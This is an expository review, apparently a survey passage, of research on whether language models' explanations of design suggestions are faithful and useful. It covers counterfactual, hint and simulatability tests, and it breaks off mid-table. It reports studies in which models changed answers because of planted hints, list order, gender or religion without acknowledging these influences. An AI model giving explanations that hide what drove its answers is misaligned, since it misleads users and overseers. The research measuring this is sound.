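# Faithfulness and usefulness of language models' explanations for design decisions

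## Explained design suggestions and what can be asked of them

Language models now propose user interfaces, machine parts and software architectures, usually with some prose supporting the proposal. A *design suggestion* is an option, a change or a complete design that a model offers to someone who has to decide on it. An *explanation* is the text in which the model gives reasons for the suggestion. Interpretability researchers want to know whether that text matches how the model arrived at its output, while researchers in human–computer interaction and engineering design want to know how it affects readers' decisions.

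In an invented example, a designer is choosing between two designs for a 3D-printed metal bracket. Bracket A weighs 240 g, takes 6 hours to print and has a stiffness of 8 kN/mm (a force of 8 kilonewtons deflects it by one millimetre). Bracket B weighs 270 g, takes 7 hours to print and has a stiffness of 11 kN/mm. The designer gives these figures to a language-model assistant, which recommends A and explains that it did so "because A is lighter". This explanation raises four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

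| Question | Name | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the difference in mass drive the recommendation? | Faithfulness | Experiments on the model |
| Is A in fact lighter? | Accuracy about the design | A scale, or the mass computed from the CAD file |
| Is low mass a good reason to choose a bracket for this job? | Quality of the rationale | The brief, and engineers who know the use |
| Does the sentence improve the designer's decision? | Usefulness | A comparison of designers with and without it |

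The answers to these questions can easily differ. Suppose that someone mistyped A's mass and the finished part weighs 290 g. If the typed figure tipped the recommendation, the explanation is faithful but false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, makes the general point that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can miss what influenced the model. Now suppose instead that the masses are right, but the assistant favours whichever option is listed first and would have recommended B had the designer typed B first. A is still lighter, so weighing the parts would confirm the explanation, but it is unfaithful because the recommendation depended on the order of the list.

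A model's explanation of a design can be inaccurate even when the model made the design itself. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Design Theater* that tools for generating interfaces failed to implement about a quarter of the design rationales they gave.

Even if mass drives the choice and A is lighter, the reason may be a poor one. If the bracket holds a sensor on a machine that never leaves the factory floor, saving 30 g doesn't matter, and A's lower stiffness may matter a good deal. A *design rationale* in the full sense gives the reasons for a decision together with the alternatives and trade-offs behind it. "Because A is lighter" is an incomplete rationale even when it is true, since it leaves out what the designer gives up by not choosing B.

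*Usefulness* is how much an explanation measurably improves a person's decision or the resulting design. A designer who already knows the masses may learn nothing from the sentence, however faithful it is. Another designer reads the unfaithful version, wonders how much stiffness was lost to save 30 g, calculates the deflection and rightly rejects A. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), lists appropriate acceptance or rejection of AI recommendations among the goals by which researchers judge usefulness. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting wrong suggestions is *overreliance*, and rejecting right ones is *underreliance*.

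### How the text comes about

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. So it matters whether the reasons come before or after the answer, and which part of a system writes them.

Many models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer. In Sun's description, the model receives a request x, draws a trace r from p(r | x), and then draws an answer y from p(y | x, r). The answer therefore depends partly on the words of the trace. For example, a remark in the trace that both brackets are stiff enough and A saves 30 g can push the model towards A. A trace can include intermediate comparisons, dropped options and doubts that never reach the final text, but not computation inside the network that is never put into words. The formula also does not require y to depend on any particular line of r, and Sun warns that a coherent trace may still rationalise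 an answer after the fact.

The vendor decides how much of the trace the designer sees. *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a developer interface that returns a summary of the full thinking process for Claude 4 models. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default, and developers have to request a summary. A summary can give the main line of the trace, but it can also leave out parts of the reasoning, as the trace itself can. Suppose the trace covers stiffness at length before returning to mass, but the summary mentions only mass. The designer then reads what looks like a record of the reasoning but doesn't see the trade-off.

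In a *post-hoc explanation*, the model first draws the answer y from p(y | x) and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. It can draw on the request, the answer and any trace still in the model's context. Herrewijnen and colleagues, following an argument by Sarkar, hold that a model produces the explanation through the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran the first time. They therefore consider a genuine report of introspection unlikely. The explanation can still be correct, because the same network, given the same figures, may well give mass the same importance on both passes. But one has to establish that agreement by experiment, because it cannot be seen from the text alone.

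Some systems produce answer and explanation together, as a draw from the joint distribution p(z, y | x). Sun notes that this coupling can make the two more consistent. But a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful, since the recommendation and the stated reason might both follow from something else, such as the order of the list. In "I recommend A because A is lighter", the choice also comes before the reason, unless the model produced a reasoning trace first. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking a model to explain itself can lower the accuracy of its answers, so the recommendation that comes with an explanation may differ from the one the designer would have received without it.

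In engineering software, the explanation may come from one component of a larger tool. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes such a tool for topology optimisation, which computes where to place material within a given space so that a part is as stiff as possible for the material it uses. A language agent turns the engineer's brief into a formal problem with supports, loads and regions that must stay solid or empty. Thirteen fixed rules check whether the problem is well posed. A numerical solver then computes the shape and certifies the numerical result. Such an agent can report what it entered and the figures the solver returns, but it can describe how the solver reached the shape only to the extent that the solver reports it.

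Each check in the tool also misses some kinds of error. The agent can add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes the material budget, and the solver will still converge. On 50 briefs that Yang and Wang wrote themselves, tools for handling geometry raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44 for their main model, but they also raised the number of wrong specifications that passed the rules and were delivered as finished. The system keeps a log of tool calls that an engineer can replay without the language model, which is good evidence of what the agent did. The specification does not record why each field has its value, so nothing in it would support a statement about the agent's reasons.

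### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The component that writes the explanation is most separate from the one that makes the decision when a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces similar ones for another model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use this case to distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its answer. Training on human explanations encourages plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

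Current models are more capable than the generators of 2020, but the distinction still matters. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) conclude that explanations written by large language models are more plausible than other kinds but still lack guarantees of faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that plausibility also depends on the reader. For example, "Because A is lighter" may satisfy a product manager, while a structural engineer would immediately ask about the load.

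Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot test whether explanations are faithful by rating them. Raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so they are rating plausibility instead. Comparing the explanation with a correct, human-written reason also fails, because a faithful explanation of a bad choice should look bad.

Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A design assistant that wrote fluent reasons for its good suggestions and clumsy ones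 for its bad suggestions would help designers in the same way, even if none of those reasons had influenced what it suggested.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people value a model's explanation as an argument to examine rather than as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. This works fairly well for the brackets, since anyone can compare A and B and decide whether mass matters. But they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with their proposal. The two claims can plausibly be reconciled if they apply to different uses of the explanation. A designer can check what it says about the bracket even if it is unfaithful. The designer might also infer from it that the assistant takes mass into account and so will do well on a drone part, but the explanation helps with that only if mass really did drive the choice.

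Faithfulness can be treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information about it. The two will therefore diverge for some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They expect this to happen to every method and consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They ask instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the input, and whether that is enough for practical use. For example, when an assistant gives mass as its reason for choosing a bracket, that explanation might be quite faithful if the brackets differ by 100 g but much less so if their masses are nearly equal. The designer needs to know how faithful such explanations are for pairs like the one being compared.

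Jacovi and Goldberg left their field the challenge of developing the measure, and the variability of language models makes this harder. The same input can produce different outputs across runs, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive. If the assistant is given the same figures in ten runs and recommends A in seven and B in three, the masses cannot account for the difference.

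### Why design is a hard case

Imteyaz and colleagues observe that most research on the faithfulness of reasoning traces uses tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or fact verification. Design problems rarely have such answers. In *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design within Information-Processing Theory*, Goel and Pirolli (1989) listed features that typical design tasks share, with architecture and engineering as their central cases. The problem statement leaves many choices open. Feedback from the world is limited, or arrives hours to months later. Answers are "neither right nor wrong, only better or worse", so designers use personal standards to judge a solution and decide when to stop.

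Neither bracket is better on every objective, so both lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Bracket A has 11% less mass than B and takes 14% less time to print, but it is 27% less stiff. A designer who weights these percentages equally gets 11 + 14 − 27 = −2 and chooses B, while one who counts mass double gets 22 + 14 − 27 = 9 and chooses A. The choice depends on the weights, which the explanation "because A is lighter" leaves out. Even if mass did decide the model's recommendation, a fuller explanation would have to include how much loss of stiffness the model treated as acceptable in exchange for lower mass.

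Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, went much further about social policy, denying that a policy can be meaningfully correct or false. A bracket is a milder case, since one that snaps under its load is wrong. But whether a bracket passes also depends on how one reads the brief. With a load of 4 kN, A deflects by 0.5 mm and B by about 0.36 mm, so a limit of 0.4 mm rules out A and a limit of 0.6 mm admits both. Briefs often leave such details open. *Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) reconstructed 36 structural design tasks from underspecified examples in research papers and computed the results under different readings. In 26 of them, the design made for the default reading failed under at least one other listed reading.

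Quality may also stay hidden until someone tests the part. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents engineering briefs and ran the resulting CAD models through finite element analysis, which predicts stresses and deflections by dividing a shape into small pieces. In 400 first attempts by agents on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, no design met every requirement. With up to ten rounds of feedback from the analysis, GPT-5.5 met them all on 9 of 50 briefs. These rates are dated because newer models have since appeared. In one repair, to a spacecraft panel, the agent kept nearly the same outer shape but corrected hidden errors in density and mass. A similar error in the brackets could make "A is lighter" false with no visible sign in the drawing. Comparing each design with a single reference would not have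 been a fair test either, because, as Son and colleagues point out, one specification admits many valid solutions.

Simulation is cheaper than other tests, but uncertainty in engineering often lasts until after costly testing or deployment, according to *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), which reports experiments in which participants chose between real jet engine brackets. This complicates appropriate reliance, because researchers can count overreliance only if they know which suggestions were wrong. If the brief sets a deflection limit of 0.4 mm, accepting bracket A is an error. If it sets no limit, accepting A is an error only relative to weights the designer has stated, and if each bracket is better in some respect, there may be no error to count.

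## Does the explanation mention what changed the suggestion?

Researchers usually cannot observe the reasoning that leads a language model to an answer, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out. They therefore test explanations by asking the model a question, changing one thing in the input and asking again. The changed input is called a *counterfactual*. If the answer differs, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

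### Swapping the brackets

A tester could check whether the bracket assistant favours the option listed first by showing it 100 pairs of brackets, each pair in both orders and with the same figures. In this invented example, the assistant recommends the same bracket in both orders for 82 pairs and changes its recommendation when the order changes for the other 18. All the explanations give mass, stiffness or print time as the reason, and none mentions order.

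Some of these flips may be chance variation between runs, but chance flips would go in each direction about equally often. Suppose the assistant picked the first-listed bracket both times in 16 of the 18 pairs, and the second-listed bracket both times in the other 2. If all the flips were chance, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.001 (*McNemar's test*). If the 2 flips towards the second position are chance, about 2 of the 16 probably are too. That leaves roughly 14 recommendations in 100 that depended on the order of the list, and the designer couldn't tell this from their explanations.

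The stated reasons may still have played a part. Perhaps mass, stiffness and print time left those pairs nearly tied, and list position decided the choice. To learn whether mass mattered, the tester has to change the masses, because swapping the order leaves them the same.

The tester also sees only inputs and outputs. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, report a claim by Parcalabescu and Frank that many faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs agree with one another. A failed test is still hard to dismiss, because order changed the recommendation and the explanation didn't mention it, whatever happened inside the network. A passed test is weaker evidence, since an explanation can name the right factor by coincidence or because it names everything.

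### Words inserted into the question

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automated the procedure by inserting words into questions. In one example, a model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to judge how this relates to the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answers "neutral", since the man may or may not be tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the suit's color.

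Atanasova and colleagues searched for such words by training a second model to propose insertions and by trying random adjectives and adverbs. They tested several setups of T5-base, a small model by today's standards, on three sets of language and common-sense questions. In the worst setup for each set, the search succeeded for 37%, 52% and 59% of the questions, meaning it found an insertion that changed the model's answer but that the explanation didn't mention. A question counted after a single such insertion, and a longer search could have found more, so these figures don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

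An inserted word can also change an answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare but did not investigate them. They seem quite likely in a design brief. If someone adds "outdoor" to the description of a bracket, the model may take corrosion into account and choose a different material. An explanation that cites corrosion but not the word "outdoor" would fail a strict test, although it tells the designer what matters.

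Random insertions can also produce odd sentences. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that such edits are often irrelevant or unlike natural inputs, and prefer to compare real cases that differ slightly.

### Hints that point to an answer

A researcher can add a cue that is likely to sway the model, instead of searching for a word that happens to matter. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They used cues such as a pattern in the positions of earlier answers, or an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

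*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to reasoning traces. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models with public weights, the newest from around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model abandoned its original answer for the hinted one. The five hints that added text were influential 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then read each trace and judged whether it presented the answer as depending on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash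 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses explained little of the difference.

Young also ran a second classifier, which accepted any trace containing a telling phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The two classifiers disagreed considerably.

| What the hint told the model | Influential hints | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
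|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

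The gap is 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion, probably because many traces mention the professor without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer. This distinction matters to designers too. "The lead engineer prefers B, and B is also stiffer" mentions the engineer, but the reader can't tell whether the model would have suggested B without that preference.

The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Neither number is a stable property of the model, so the ranking of hints may carry over to design better than the percentages do. A brief that mentions a senior colleague's favourite option, or a chat in which the assistant has already recommended one,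 resembles the two kinds of hint that, according to Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged least. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, and most cues in a design brief would look helpful.

A designer who reads only a model's final answer may miss an acknowledgement that appears in its reasoning. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so the final text may simply have been too short to include reasons.

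Hints provide evidence about faithfulness only when the model follows them. If a model ignores every hint, the acknowledgement rate is undefined, and its explanations may be faithful or unfaithful about everything else. Mayne and colleagues argue that this evidence disappears as models become more capable. The models Young tested still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average, but a stronger model may follow too few to judge its explanations.

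### Influences that nobody planted

Ordinary details of a case, like planted hints, can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. They then swapped the genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same. The model now chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials, though it should have stayed with the younger candidate if those qualities had decided its answer. In both versions, the explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. For example, one cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills before the swap, and another cited the older candidate's experience after it.

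Newer models can fail in a similar way. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

Matton's swap required someone to suspect gender first. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for attributes to test. For each task, a language model read 30 sample cases and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of each case, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed it. The researchers used McNemar's test to compare the decisions on the two versions, correcting for the number of attributes they tried. They reported an attribute as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifted decisions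 significantly and the model being tested cited it as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so some of the attributes they found could be legitimate criteria that the model failed to mention.

They applied this to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models from 2025. The unmentioned attributes shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. One test used pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one flipped pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness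 in the other.

The 12.4% needs some care because each version received only one response. Some decisions probably flipped by chance, and a faithful explanation of those would not mention religion. The method did well on a test with known answers. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes, and the search found 34 of the 40 hidden instructions. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly.

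A model could just as fluently describe bracket A's lower stiffness as "acceptable for this load" or "a serious weakness". If its choice of phrase depends on something else in the prompt, checking the stiffness would not reveal that.

An explanation can name a factor without telling the reader how it affected the suggestion. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to applicants' demographic details more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues found that their detector tended to count such remarks as citations. If the detail did affect the decision, the remark misleads the reader more than omitting the detail would.

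### Measuring degrees of influence

Siegel and colleagues identified a loophole in counting only unmentioned changes. In the inserted-word test, a model that repeats the entire question as its explanation gets a perfect score because it always mentions the inserted word. A model's explanations are informative only if they mention influential factors more often than factors that made no difference.

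The original test also ignored changes in probability that did not flip the answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured how far an edit moves the model's whole distribution of answers, using the *total variation distance*. If P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the edit, then

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose swapping the order lowers the probability of recommending bracket A from 0.80 to 0.55, and so raises the probability of recommending B from 0.20 to 0.45. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, although A is the more likely recommendation in both orders.

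Their *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) then computes the correlation, over many edits, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the edit:

CCT = [(T₁ − T₀) / s] × √(m(1 − m))

T₁ is the average distance for edits that the explanation mentions, T₀ the average for those it doesn't, s the standard deviation of all the distances, and m the share of edits mentioned. The score is positive when explanations tend to mention the edits with larger effects, and zero when mentions are unrelated to the size of an edit's effect.

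The two measures can disagree. Llama 2 70B's explanations failed to mention 24% of the insertions that changed its answer on a set of common-sense questions, against 29% on a set of sentence pairs, so the common-sense explanations look more faithful by the older count. But their CCT was only 0.083, against 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The common-sense explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

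Short explanations have the opposite problem, because a model may leave out a smaller influence to keep the explanation short. "Because A is lighter", for example, gives only one reason. The correlation allows for this to some extent, since an explanation that mentions only the strongest influences can still score well. But even a short explanation should mention a factor that flipped the recommendation.

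Computing a CCT requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which a designer using a commercial assistant may not have. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which correlates whether the explanation mentions a change to the prompt with whether that change flipped the answer. The phi-CCT predicts most of the variation in the original score.

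The 100 bracket swaps cannot produce such a correlation on their own, because none of the explanations mentioned order and there is no variation to correlate. Suppose the tester adds a second experiment and exchanges the masses of the two brackets in each pair. This flips 60 recommendations, and all 100 explanations mention mass. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, sort edits into four groups, which for the brackets look like this (again with invented numbers):

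| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation flips | 60 (mass) | 18 (order) |
| Recommendation stays | 40 (mass) | 82 (order) |

The correlation is (60 × 82 − 18 × 40) / √(78 × 122 × 100 × 100), or about 0.43. It is positive because changing mass alters more recommendations than changing order does. But the explanations mention mass even when changing it makes no difference, and they never mention order. A designer needs the four counts for each factor because the combined score doesn't show either pattern.

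Training can help models mention what changed their answers. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with a reward for mentioning an inserted word or a user's opinion if and only if it had changed the answer. Phi-CCT scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. In a separate experiment, the models learned to predict which edits would change their answers but still struggled to mention those edits in their explanations. Predicting what affects a decision and reporting it therefore seem to be partly separate skills. Training on one kind of edit also carried over poorly to the other, so a model that has learned to report inserted words might still fail to mention list order.

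### Comparing several reasons at once

A design explanation usually weighs several considerations, and a tester may want to know whether it gives each of them the right prominence. Matton and colleagues provide a measure for this, which they call *causal concept faithfulness*. A concept is a meaningful part of the question, such as a candidate's age or a bracket's mass. Its causal effect is the average change in the model's answers when the concept takes other values:

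CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Here x is the original question, c′ runs over the alternative values of concept C, and Y is the answer. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations that imply C influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. Matton and colleagues estimate these quantities with a statistical model that pools information from similar questions, because separate estimates from a few samples would be too noisy.

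Applied to one pair of brackets, the measure might give these invented values:

| Factor | Causal effect | Explanations that imply it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.50 | 95% |
| List order | 0.40 | 0% |
| Stiffness | 0.10 | 30% |
| Print time | 0.05 | 40% |

The correlation is about 0.35 across all four factors, but without list order it is about 0.97, and the explanations look almost perfectly faithful. The result therefore depends heavily on whether anyone thought to test order. Matton and colleagues have a language model list the concepts in each question's context. For the brackets, such a list would probably include mass, stiffness and print time, but not the position of each bracket in the prompt. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues has the same weakness, since it can only test attributes that the model or a person proposes.

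Matton and colleagues also assume that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. That is reasonable for a candidate's age and gender, but engineering quantities depend on one another. Making a bracket thicker typically adds mass, stiffness and print time. If a tester lowers the mass but leaves the stiffness alone, the edited figures may describe a part that nobody could print. The model's response to an impossible bracket may be weak evidence of how it chooses between real ones. Comparing pairs of real brackets from a catalogue would avoid this problem, but several properties would then differ at once, so the tester could not attribute a change in the model's suggestion to one of them.

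### Order, wording and images in design comparisons

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between designs. The closest to the bracket swap is Young's sixth hint, which added no text but reordered the options so that a chosen wrong answer came first. Models switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. List order therefore had little influence on answers to exam questions, but these questions have correct answers that most of the models usually knew. Order could plausibly matter more when two designs have different strengths and there is no correct answer. Young's phrase-matching classifier had no inserted text to look for in these runs, so the study doesn't usefully measure how often models acknowledged the effect of order.

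In loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues found that a more formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 for Gemma 3 27B, largely without the models acknowledging it. A design proposal in polished prose might gain a similar advantage over a clumsily written one with the same drawings and figures. A tester could check this by swapping the writing styles of the two descriptions, and could test for brand preference by swapping the manufacturers' names. The loan percentages do not transfer to designs, so testers would need to measure the size of both effects directly.

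Many design suggestions depend on images, which need a different kind of edit. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an image editor removed one object from each of several thousand photographs. Eight models that accept images and text answered questions about the original and edited versions. Their explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the answer probabilities, and sometimes mentioned objects whose removal had hardly changed them.

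Explanations written after the answer tracked these shifts more closely than reasoning written before it. Siegel and colleagues had found the same on sentence pairs, though not on every task. An explanation written afterward may therefore sometimes be the better guide to which parts of the input mattered.

The visual study also computed a simple score that counts an explanation as a failure only if the answer flips and the explanation omits the change. Because most edits don't flip the answer, nearly every model scored close to the maximum. The bracket assistant would score 1 − 18/100 = 0.82 even though it never mentioned order. Its rate of mention among the 18 recommendations that flipped is zero, and that number is more useful to a designer.

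Editing photographs can introduce errors. Automatic filters discarded about 60% of the candidate pairs. In a sample of the rest, human annotators judged that the editor had removed the right object 93% of the time and that the question still made sense 86% of the time. To check whether editing marks were causing the changes in answers, the researchers also had the editor reproduce images without removing anything, which shifted the answers less. Designers don't need to retouch pictures, because they can delete a button from an interface file or a rib from a CAD model and render the picture again.

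When the model creates a design from scratch, there is no pair of options to flip between. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with any relevant measurement of the output. For a bracket, this could be its mass or material, and for an interface, the number of steps to complete a purchase. Generated designs vary between runs, so the tester would need several designs from each version of the brief before attributing a difference to the edit. The tester would then check, as with the 100 pairs, whether the explanations mention the line in the brief that changed the designs.

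## Does the explanation predict the model's other choices?

A designer who reads "because A is lighter" will probably expect the assistant to prefer the lighter bracket in the next pair too. Researchers can test such expectations by showing an observer a model's answer in one case, with its explanation, and asking what the model will answer in a similar case. *Simulatability* is how well the observer predicts that answer. The rationale for the test is that a faithful explanation reveals what the model bases its decisions on, so it should make other decisions easier to predict.

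An explanation can help a reader predict the assistant's choice in a new case even if it doesn't name exactly what changed. A reader who knows that the assistant based its choice of an outdoor bracket on corrosion can guess what it will suggest for a bracket on a boat.

### Predicting answers from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studied *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well people can infer a model's answers to related questions from its explanation of one answer. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where few people eat pork. A reader would expect pork belly to be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

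For each explanation, language models wrote six or ten related questions. Observers skipped the questions that the explanation didn't settle and inferred how the model that gave the explanation would answer the rest. *Precision* is the share of these inferences that matched the model's actual answers. *Generality* is how varied the questions are. "Because A is lighter" has some generality, since it applies to any pair of brackets with different masses. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and generality.

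On yes-or-no questions about general facts, precision was 77% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. In another task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a post with two replies and picked the one people would prefer, which resembles choosing between two designs. Precision there was 85% to 93%, although GPT-4 made the inferences instead of people. Explanations that people rated as more plausible were hardly more precise (a correlation of about 0.02), so designers' opinions of an explanation can't replace testing whether it predicts the model's other choices.

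Precision also reflects the observer's general knowledge. Someone who knows the facts can often predict a capable model's answer without any explanation. Prediction is harder when it depends on something the model believes but hasn't stated. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's study, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Similarly, an assistant might recommend aluminium "because it resists corrosion" and then choose an alloy that corrodes easily for the next part. The explanation could still be faithful if the assistant wrongly believes that this alloy resists corrosion too.

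### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation helps predict its other answers, beyond what general knowledge allows. The model being tested, called the *reference model*, reads a short description, such as an employee's age, job, pay and length of service, predicts whether the employee will leave soon, and explains why. A *predictor model* sees this description, the reference model's answer and a description of a second employee. It then predicts the reference model's answer about the second employee twice, once without the explanation and once with it.

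The second employee comes from the same dataset and differs from the first in at most two features. Keeping the two cases similar reduces the need to guess what else affects the reference model's choices. Using existing records avoids impossible combinations of features, which can arise when researchers change one concept at a time, as they do to measure causal concept faithfulness. When Mayne and colleagues applied that method to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at or after 40.

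Their measure is the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanation removed a net 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the predictors did worse with the explanation. A rise from 95% to 96.5% also gives 0.30, so the two accuracies are worth reporting alongside the score.

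### Results for 18 models

In early 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Five datasets contain real records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank customers. The sixth contains synthetic employee records, and the seventh contains program-generated dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors.

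Explanations improved average accuracy for every reference model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows two models from each family, the smaller one first. Its last column gives the share of cases where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
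|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
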